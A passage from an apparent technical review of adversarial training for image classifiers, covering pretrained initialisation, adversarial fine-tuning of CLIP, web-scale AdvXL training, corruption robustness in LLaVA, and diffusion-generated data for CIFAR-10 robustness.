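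Starting from ImageNet-21K weights made training faster. After 100 passes through the data, the pretrained Swin-B was already about as robust as the network trained from scratch. But its clean accuracy fell early in fine-tuning and only partly recovered. Liu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on a new objective.

The network could plausibly forget what it learned in pretraining, because the pretraining images affect adversarial training only through the starting weights. The fine-tuning loss does not reward the network for preserving what it learned from them. Carmon and colleagues instead included the extra images in the adversarial training itself, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about seven points. AdvXL does the same with web-scale data.

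The two theoretical accounts of the accuracy loss lead to different predictions about starting from pretrained weights. In the earlier regression example, the true weights are 1 and 0, and the one informative training example only requires them to sum to 1. Gradient descent moves to the closest weights to its starting point that fit the data. If it starts from 0 and 0, it reaches 0.5 and 0.5. If pretraining has brought the weights to 1 and 0.2, it reaches 0.9 and 0.1, and each squared error is 25 times smaller. So when the accuracy loss comes from too little data, good starting weights can supply information that the fine-tuning data lack.

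In the feature account, the network has to stop using patterns that an attacker can reverse, and good starting weights cannot change which patterns those are. If pretraining improved accuracy by teaching the network more of these patterns, successful adversarial training would have to remove that improvement. Real networks may fall between these cases. Clean accuracy could drop during fine-tuning because the network forgets what it learned from data it no longer sees, because training removes the patterns an attacker can reverse, or both.

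### When a pretrained start helps

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, reported much larger benefits. They started with networks that had standard training on ImageNet, with no additional images. They then trained them against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 for 50 passes and measured accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. They also tested ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which were not used in training. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the image, so a limit on it still allows large changes to a few pixels.

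Some of the networks had a convolutional stem, meaning that a few small convolutional layers process the image before the main network. This replaces the usual step of cutting the image directly into patches. The table compares training from random and from pretrained weights, with only basic augmentation.

| Network | Start | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ2, budget 2 (%) | ℓ1, budget 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
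| ConvNeXt-T | Random | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Pretrained | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | Random | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | Pretrained | 69.1 | 42.2 | 42.4 | 19.7 |
| ViT-S | Random | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | Pretrained | 66.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | Random | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |
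| ViT-S with convolutional stem | Pretrained | 71.2 | 44.3 | 47.1 | 23.2 |

Starting from pretrained weights raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 4.5 to 9.9 points in every pair. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the early stages of training. Adversarial training on ImageNet is difficult to optimise and sometimes fails completely, and a network that already classifies clean images well has an easier start.

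These gains are compatible with Liu and colleagues' null result for Swin-B. The randomly initialized networks in the table trained for only 50 passes through the data, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 300. If pretraining mostly saves time, its benefit should be large in a short run and shrink to little as training gets longer. Singh and colleagues did not include a 300-pass run from random weights in their ablation, so it doesn't measure how much of the advantage would remain.

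In both studies, adding millions of images used only in standard pretraining had little effect on final robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that starting from ImageNet-21K weights gave no further benefit over starting from ImageNet weights.

Singh and colleagues also argue that a pretrained start makes heavy data augmentation usable, which might explain why Debenedetti and colleagues had to remove it from their XCiT recipe. Adding heavy augmentation to a pretrained start raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by another 4.9 points, but ViT-S's by only 0.1. No network in the ablation combined heavy augmentation with random weights. Heavy augmentation also helped Liu and colleagues' Swin-S, which had no pretraining. A pretrained start may help, but it isn't always necessary, and the architecture seems to matter too.

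The results for unseen attacks are less consistent. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 robustness by 13.5 points, but by only 2.2 points when the model had a convolutional stem, and it slightly lowered ViT-S's. So pretraining doesn't reliably make a network resist a wider range of changes. These tests are also weak evidence of robustness to fog, because ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are small changes that an attacker chooses for a particular network.

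### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Most people who fine-tune a network have far fewer images than ImageNet contains. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this case with 40 pretrained convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks of 5 to 90 million parameters. The six target datasets, which include flowers, cars, aircraft and satellite images, have about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each.

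The study compares three ways of fine-tuning: updating all the weights for 50 passes, updating all of them for 5 passes, and updating only the final layer for 50 passes. It also compares two losses. One is ordinary adversarial training on attacked images. The other is TRADES, which adds a penalty for changing the prediction to the usual loss on the clean image:

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

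Here x′ is the attacked image, f gives the network's predicted probabilities, and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. KL measures how much the prediction on x′ differs from the prediction on x. β is the weight of that penalty, and the study sets it to 1.

All combinations together make 1,440 trained networks. Each took five tests: clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions. The main results combine all five. Dividing the published totals by 30, for five tests on six datasets, gives these average accuracies for two architectures after 50 passes of full fine-tuning:

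| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B, ordinary (%) | ConvNeXt-B, TRADES (%) | ViT-B, ordinary (%) | ViT-B, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 48.0 | 54.7 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-21K, standard | 53.3 | 66.0 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, on 2 billion image-text pairs | 51.4 | 64.7 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 45.9 | 55.4 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

The ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned with TRADES has the highest average of all the networks, at 66.0%. With the same loss, pretraining on ImageNet alone gives 11 points less. But the larger dataset lowers ViT-B's average by 11 points with TRADES and by 8.6 with ordinary adversarial training. With TRADES, the smaller ConvNeXt-T also scores lower when pretrained on ImageNet-21K (50.2%) than on ImageNet (52.0%). Pretraining on more data therefore doesn't reliably give a better robust network, even when the target dataset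 is small.

When fine-tuning was limited to 5 passes or to the final layer, the networks that were already robust beforehand ranked highest. This makes sense because a new final layer cannot repair features that an attacker can already manipulate. However, the highest average accuracy was only about 26% after 5 passes and 30% with only the final layer updated, compared with 66% after full fine-tuning.

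Differences of a few points between rows may be unreliable. The study gave each configuration the same computing time for tuning, so large networks got fewer trials than small ones. A network may rank low because its settings were poor rather than because its pretraining was unsuitable. This could explain part of ViT-B's deficit, though both architectures in the table are similar in size.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

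CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. It can do this even for classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize.

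Liu and colleagues used only CLIP's image encoder and adversarially trained it as an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They explain the drop in robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8% by arguing that CLIP's features depend on the text they were learned with, so without the text encoder the network has to rebuild its features during fine-tuning and does not fully adapt to the attacks. They based this on the loss and accuracy curves during training, which show that the network changed a lot but don't show why.

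The results from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggest that separation from the text encoder is unlikely to be the full explanation. Its CLIP networks also lost their text encoders, but ConvNeXt-B did better from CLIP than from standard ImageNet pretraining with both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. ViT-B did worse from CLIP with ordinary adversarial training, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but slightly better with TRADES. Whether CLIP is a good starting point therefore depends on the architecture and the loss. The loss may matter because TRADES keeps clean images in training, which may help the network preserve features it already has. The studies use different datasets and CLIP models trained on different data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

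Two methods designed for CLIP avoid the abrupt change of task. TeCoA attacks the image and trains the image encoder to match the result to the text embedding of the correct class. FARE uses neither labels nor text. It trains the new encoder φ so that its embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original encoder φ₀'s embedding of the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

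FARE directly discourages forgetting, because its loss rises as the encoder's embeddings move away from the original ones. But the loss compares the two encoders only on training images and small perturbations of them. A foggy photograph lies far outside those perturbations, so the fine-tuned encoder could match the original embeddings on clear photographs and still differ on foggy ones. Good clean accuracy after TeCoA or FARE would therefore not show that CLIP had kept its corruption accuracy, which has to be measured on the same corrupted images before and after fine-tuning.

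### Whether corruption robustness survives fine-tuning

The most direct before-and-after evidence still comes from CrossViT-18, where adversarial examples caused only part of the rise in corruption error. Fine-tuning with rotations but no adversarial examples caused about half of the total rise in error on low contrast and almost 40% of the rise on fog. Someone who compared only the original network with the adversarially fine-tuned one would wrongly attribute the whole rise to adversarial examples.

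The larger studies mostly omit results needed to measure the conflict between adversarial and corruption robustness. Liu and colleagues' test of starting weights and the main ablation by Singh and colleagues report accuracy on clean images and under attack, but not on common corruptions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* does test corruptions, but its rankings combine them with the other four tests. It includes contrast and snow but not fog, and applies every corruption at a middle severity. The study also has no networks fine-tuned without attacks, so even separate corruption scores could not show how much adversarial training had reduced corruption robustness.

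It does report that, across its networks, clean accuracy correlates more strongly with accuracy on corrupted images than with accuracy under any of the attacks. This suggests that when starting from pretrained weights improves clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning, it will usually improve corruption accuracy too. But all of these networks were adversarially trained, so the better ones could do better on corrupted images even if all of them do worse than standard networks.

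Liu and colleagues' benchmark comes close to an answer for Swin-B. Four ImageNet-C scores are needed, one for each combination of random or pretrained start and standard or adversarial training. Three are available, given here as 1−mCE:

| Training on ImageNet | Random start | ImageNet-21K start |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.6 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial | 39.3 | not reported |

The robust network's corruption score of 39.3 appears to come from a random start, because that network's robust accuracy in the main results, 57.3%, matches the random-start run in the test of starting weights. The corruption score for adversarial training from pretrained weights is therefore missing. Pretraining raises the standard network's score by 10.8 points. If adversarial training kept all of that gain, the missing score would be about 50, and the corruption gap between the standard and robust networks would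 stay at 6.3 points. If it kept none, the missing score would be about 39 and the gap would grow to 17 points.

The Swin-L result is weak evidence that most of the gain disappears. Liu and colleagues say that ImageNet-21K weights made it practical to train larger robust networks, so Swin-L probably started from them. The robust Swin-L scores 43.4, only 4.1 points above the robust Swin-B, and moving from Swin-S to Swin-B had already added 2.2 points without a switch to pretrained weights. If Swin-L did start from pretrained weights, a ten-point gain is unlikely to have survived. Testing the ImageNet-21K Swin-B on ImageNet-C would measure the remaining gain directly.

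## Adversarial training on a billion web images

A network that starts from standard pretrained weights can lose much of what it learned once adversarial training begins, because fine-tuning does not use the pretraining images. One way to avoid this is to make the pretraining adversarial too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did so in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, trains vision transformers of up to a billion weights on web collections of up to 1.3 billion captioned images. The earlier robust ImageNet networks they compared it with had at most about 200 million weights. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes another source of extra data, 300 million synthetic images.

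### Making the training affordable

Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that training on the same number of images at full resolution, with strong attacks throughout, would have cost about 250 times as much as the previous best robust network. AdvXL cuts this to about 12 times by splitting the training into two stages:

1. A long pretraining stage uses images shrunk from 224×224 to 112×112 pixels and attacks of a single step. A transformer with 16-pixel patches then processes 49 patches per image instead of 196, which takes about a quarter of the compute.
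2. A short fine-tuning stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks.

The researchers tested these choices on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20). Pretraining on full-size images gave 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy, and shrinking the images lowered these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the image patches saved as much compute as shrinking the images but gave only 67.3% and 46.5%.

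Robust accuracy hardly changed with the number of attack steps during pretraining, staying between 52.5% and 52.6% for one, two or three steps. The number of steps mattered more during fine-tuning, where going from one to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%, so the usual trade-off remained. Without fine-tuning, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

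Shrinking an image also removes its finest detail, so AdvXL networks train mostly on lower frequencies. If relying on low frequencies causes errors on fog, training on shrunken images could cause more of them. The ablation did not test corrupted images, so it cannot show whether this happens.

### Captions in place of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the attacker needs a different loss to raise. AdvXL uses the one from CLIP. If $h^I_i$ is the embedding of image i and $h^T_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1, half of the loss for that image is

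$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The other half of the loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The attacker perturbs the image to raise the loss, and training then adjusts the image encoder to lower it.

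In an invented example, a batch has three captions and τ is 0.05. An image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the others. Its own caption gets 87% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.14. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.22, 0.26 and 0.10, that caption's share falls to 30% and the loss rises to 1.20.

The text encoder comes from earlier CLIP-style training and stays frozen, so the caption embeddings are fixed targets. The encoder's size made almost no difference in tests with three versions. AdvXL trains the image encoder on attacked images from the beginning, whereas TeCoA, which also matches attacked images to text embeddings, adapts a finished CLIP image encoder. After training on web images, AdvXL fine-tunes the network on ImageNet.

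### Clean and robust accuracy at different scales

Wang, Li and colleagues varied the network, the data and the length of training. The two web collections are LAION-400M, with 400 million images, and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion. The sample counts include repeats, so 256 million samples are 200 passes through ImageNet, and 5.12 billion are about four passes through DataComp-1B. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

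| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Pretraining samples | Compute | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
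| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Clean accuracy rises by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7 from the first row to the last. At this scale, a robust network can become more accurate on attacked images without losing accuracy on clean ones.

Only one comparison isolates the effect of the data. With ViT-L and 256 million samples, adding ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4. Tripling the number of samples then raised clean accuracy by another 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. The gains from web data were much larger, but they combine the effects of more distinct images, longer training and captions instead of labels. The DataComp-1B run also used a larger network than the LAION-400M run, smaller pretraining images (84×84 pixels) and two-step attacks. These runs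 therefore don't show how much a billion images would add if everything else stayed the same.

Increasing network size seems to help more when there is more training data. On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, but with ImageNet-21K and longer training, the same change added 2.2 points. This fits the common finding that larger networks need more data to benefit from their size.

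The table does not distinguish the finite-sample account of the trade-off from the feature account, because a robust network can improve with more data under both. The accounts differ on the gap between a robust network and a standard network trained on the same images, but the main paper includes no standard network trained that way.

### The largest network under other attacks

The final ViT-H and ViT-g networks trained for five more passes through ImageNet at 336×336 pixels. The results below are for AutoAttack on 5,000 images. All the networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The two earlier networks are Swin-L, from Liu and colleagues, and ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem, from Singh and colleagues.

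| Network | Test image width | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ2, budget 2 (%) | ℓ1, budget 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 224 | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

ViT-g beats the best earlier results by 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points under the three attacks, so its robustness extends to norms not used in its training. This is less surprising for ℓ2 than it sounds, because an ℓ2 budget of 2, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each value by only about 1.3/255, well inside the training budget of 4/255 in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 attack can exceed that training budget only by concentrating its changes on fewer values.

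Image size also affects these two columns. The same ConvNeXt-L gains 9 points under the ℓ2 attack and almost 12 under the ℓ1 attack when the test images grow from 224 to 320 pixels, because the attacker's total budget is spread over twice as many pixels. The 320-pixel version is the fair comparison for AdvXL, and AdvXL's lead over it is still large.

Going from ViT-H to ViT-g added 1.2 points of ℓ∞ robustness but no clean accuracy. Both reach 83.9% on clean images, compared with 83.8% for Liu and colleagues' standard ConvNeXt-B, which has under a tenth of ViT-g's weights and was trained only on ImageNet. A fairer comparison is a standard ViT-g trained on a billion web images, which would probably do better than that ConvNeXt-B, so robustness may still lower clean accuracy.

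### ViT and ConvNeXt change places

Under the AdvXL recipe, ConvNeXt-B did slightly better than ViT-B when trained on ImageNet alone, with 73.9% clean and 54.2% robust accuracy against 73.0% and 52.5%. With LAION-400M and larger models, ViT-L did better than ConvNeXt-L, reaching 80.5% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy against 77.9% and 58.5%.

Vision transformers may therefore gain more from web-scale adversarial training than convolutional networks. But network size increased along with the amount of data, and there is only one run of each kind. The recipe may also favour ViT, since Wang, Li and colleagues developed it on a ViT-B. They could not train Swin this way without changing its design, because the shrunken images leave its last stage with a 3×3 grid, which is smaller than its 7×7 attention windows.

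### A robust CLIP trained from scratch

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, the main AdvXL paper, reports no ImageNet-C scores. UCSC-VLAA, the laboratory behind it, has published the weights of the final ViT-H and ViT-g with evaluation scripts in the paper's code repository, but a search found no ImageNet-C scores for either network. Both networks probably do better on corruptions than earlier robust networks, because clean and corruption accuracy tend to be closely related among robust networks. It is unknown whether they come close to standard networks trained on the same data.

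Two members of the AdvXL team later took the idea further. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained ΔCLIP, a ViT-H that learns from attacked DataComp-1B images and skips the ImageNet fine-tuning. It classifies images by comparing them with text, like the original CLIP. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Image width | Attack steps | Budget | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
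| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Wang, Xie and colleagues say the robustness comes with little or no loss of performance on clean data. They compared ΔCLIP with two standard CLIP networks, one from OpenAI and one from the OpenCLIP project. The last column gives accuracy under two strong gradient attacks at 4/255, on 1,000 images from each set.

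| Test set | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L (%) | OpenCLIP, ViT-L (%) | ΔCLIP, ViT-H (%) | ΔCLIP under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 84.9 | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 57.4 |

ΔCLIP does better than OpenAI's network on art and sketches but worse on difficult photographs and unusual viewpoints, the same pattern that Liu and colleagues found in smaller robust networks. These losses disappear when the baseline is OpenCLIP. Neither baseline is a good match, because both are smaller networks trained on about 400 million images each. A fair test of the "little or no cost" claim would compare ΔCLIP with a standard ViT-H trained on the same DataComp-1B images and captions.

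ΔCLIP still loses some accuracy. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it scores 37.8%, while OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's networks all score between 61% and 63%. The main tests do not include ImageNet-C. The last training stage used a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog and contrast was lower with larger budgets.

### Fog and low contrast in a vision-language model

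The closest thing to a corruption test of these networks comes from a different task. LLaVA describes images and answers questions about them. An image encoder converts the picture into embeddings, a small network maps these to inputs for a language model, and the language model writes the reply. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built versions of LLaVA with different image encoders and tested them on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

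One encoder was AdvXL's ViT-g. Another, AdvXLCLIP-L, had adversarial pretraining on web images and captions but no ImageNet fine-tuning. AdvXLCLIP-L is the more useful of the two here because it has the same ViT-L design as the standard encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, and performs almost as well on clean images. In captioning, it scores 120.3 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote, compared with 121.3 for CLIP. Under a 100-step attack at 4/255, its score falls to 102.3, while CLIP's falls to 12.9.

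Malik and colleagues reported how much of its score each system loses between the mildest and the most severe level of a corruption:

$$\mathrm{drop} = 100\times\frac{S_1 - S_5}{S_1}$$

The table gives these drops in per cent for captioning and for two question sets, VQAv2 and OKVQA. The last row is an average of the published figures.

| Corruption | Captions, CLIP | Captions, AdvXLCLIP-L | VQAv2, CLIP | VQAv2, AdvXLCLIP-L | OKVQA, CLIP | OKVQA, AdvXLCLIP-L |
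|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.9 | 13.3 | 37.0 | 15.9 | 37.0 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 47.5 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 18.2 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 23.7 | 35.6 | 18.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 3.0 | 10.4 | −0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Mean of the 13 other than fog and contrast | 24.5 | 29.2 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

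The weakness on fog and contrast remains after adversarial pretraining on web-scale data. At the lowest contrast, the robust system keeps about 5% of its captioning score, while the standard one keeps 69%. On the other 13 corruptions, the robust encoder does somewhat worse in captioning and slightly better on both sets of questions. Scores drop less on questions than in captioning, probably because a language model can often guess an answer from the wording alone.

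These figures are drops measured from the mildest severity, not ImageNet-C accuracies, so they miss any damage already done at that severity. The two encoders were also trained on different images, which could explain some of the smaller differences in the table but probably not a drop on fog that is four times as large.

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reported the captioning figures for CLIP and ViT-g a year earlier, so the two papers count as one measurement. The 2025 experiments fine-tuned the whole language model, whereas the 2026 paper mostly used a lighter method, so the AdvXLCLIP-L column may come from a slightly different set-up.

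Scale did help with some corruptions. Malik and colleagues also tested FARE's ViT-L, which was made robust by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet. Its captioning score drops by an average of 51.6% over the 15 corruptions, compared with 35.7% for AdvXLCLIP-L, and by 84.3% on fog, compared with 60.8%. On contrast, however, FARE does better than both AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXL's ViT-g on all three tasks, with drops of 94.0%, 30.7% and 26.0%. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the web-scale encoders beat the earlier robust ones on every type of corruption.

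Web-scale training may help little with contrast because extra images don't change the perturbation budget. ViT-g was trained with a budget of 4/255, so it would still ignore the small differences that make up a low-contrast picture. Fog also reduces contrast but leaves more of the picture intact, which might be why web-scale training recovered part of the loss on fog.

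## Adding diffusion-generated images to adversarial training

AdvXL gets its extra images from the web. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the usual source of more, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn because it contained offensive images. Researchers have instead trained image generators on the 50,000 images and added the output to adversarial training. This has raised both clean and robust accuracy, so it might also shrink the corruption gap, but a search found no published comparison that measures this directly.

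### How the procedure works

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such models in three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model and a standard classifier on the original training set.
2. Generate a large number of images, usually a million or more, and label them with the standard classifier.
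3. Adversarially train a new classifier on batches that mix real and generated images.

This is Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training with generated images in place of unlabelled photographs. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathrm{real}}\big[L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta,x,y)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{generated}}\big[L_{\mathrm{worst}}(\theta,x,f_s(x))\big]$$

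Here α is the share of real images and $f_s(x)$ is the label the standard classifier gives x. With α = 0.3, a pass of 50,000 images contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones. Because the number of images per pass stays the same, a pass takes no longer than before, however many images the generator has made.

Generated images can help even when their labels are quite poor. When Gowal and colleagues used a labelling network that was only 74.5% accurate, the robust network reached 58.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.4% without generated images. Some later diffusion models take the class as an input, so their images need no separate labelling.

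### Why generated images help without new photographs

The generator learns only from the 50,000 original images, so it cannot add new information about the world. Its images help because adversarial training overfits badly on a small dataset. After enough passes through the data, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on test images, an effect called robust overfitting.

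Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of adding generated images with WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 36 million weights. They trained each network for 400 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255, at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at best point (%) | Robust accuracy at end (%) |
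|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 88.2 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 1 million | 91.1 | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 91.2 | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Without generated images, the network loses nine points of robust accuracy by the end of training, and adding 500,000 of them prevents this loss. Adding more helps little at this network size and training length, but it makes longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

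The generator contributes plausible images that lie between and around the training examples. Gowal and colleagues argued that extra images should ideally come from the same distribution as the training images without duplicating them. To test a generator against this ideal, they pooled 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, then found the most similar other image in the pool for each generated image. Ideally, a third of these neighbours would come from each group. For their diffusion model, 29% came from the training set, 29% from the test set and 42% from other generated images. For MixUp, which blends existing images, 90% came from the training set. This may be why MixUp does little for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

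Even very unrealistic images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from these distributions. Adding the images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, gave a theoretical condition for robustness to carry over from generated images to real ones. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image in distribution D to the nearest image that classifier h gets wrong. If the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ contain each class equally often, then

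$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\le W(D,\tilde D)$$

W is the smallest average distance that the images of each class must move to turn one distribution into the other. Robustness learned on generated images therefore carries over if those images are close enough to real ones. In the experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on a million diffusion images and no real ones reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real images.

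### Progress on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 60.7% by adding a million diffusion-generated images to its training data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one measurement. In a separate experiment, Sehwag and colleagues used generated images to raise robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6% for a WideResNet-34-10 and from 48.7% to 55.7% for a ResNet-18.

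These three papers used DDPM, an early diffusion model. Wang, Pang and colleagues switched to a newer one, EDM, whose images match real ones more closely. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images as a pretrained network represents them. Lower is better, and EDM scored 1.8 against DDPM's 3.3. When the team cut the number of denoising steps to make the images worse, FID rose to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%.

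FID is less reliable for comparing different types of generator. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator, had a slightly better FID than the diffusion model, but a classifier trained only on the GAN's images was eight points less robust than one trained only on the diffusion model's images.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues increased the number of generated images to 300 million. The table shows the main results under AutoAttack at 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million weights.

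| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3 | 57.1 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.5 | 64.2 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3 | 70.7 |
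| Bartoldson and colleagues | large WideResNet | 300 million | – | 74 |

The rows also differ in training length and other settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the images. The earlier table for WideResNet-28-10 isolates it better, because only the number of generated images changes.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of images and F for the FID, it can be written as

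$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

L is the combined test loss on clean and attacked images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The third sets a minimum loss that only better images can lower.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with perfect images and no limit on size. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the prediction is a long extrapolation from networks with robust accuracy of 74% or below.

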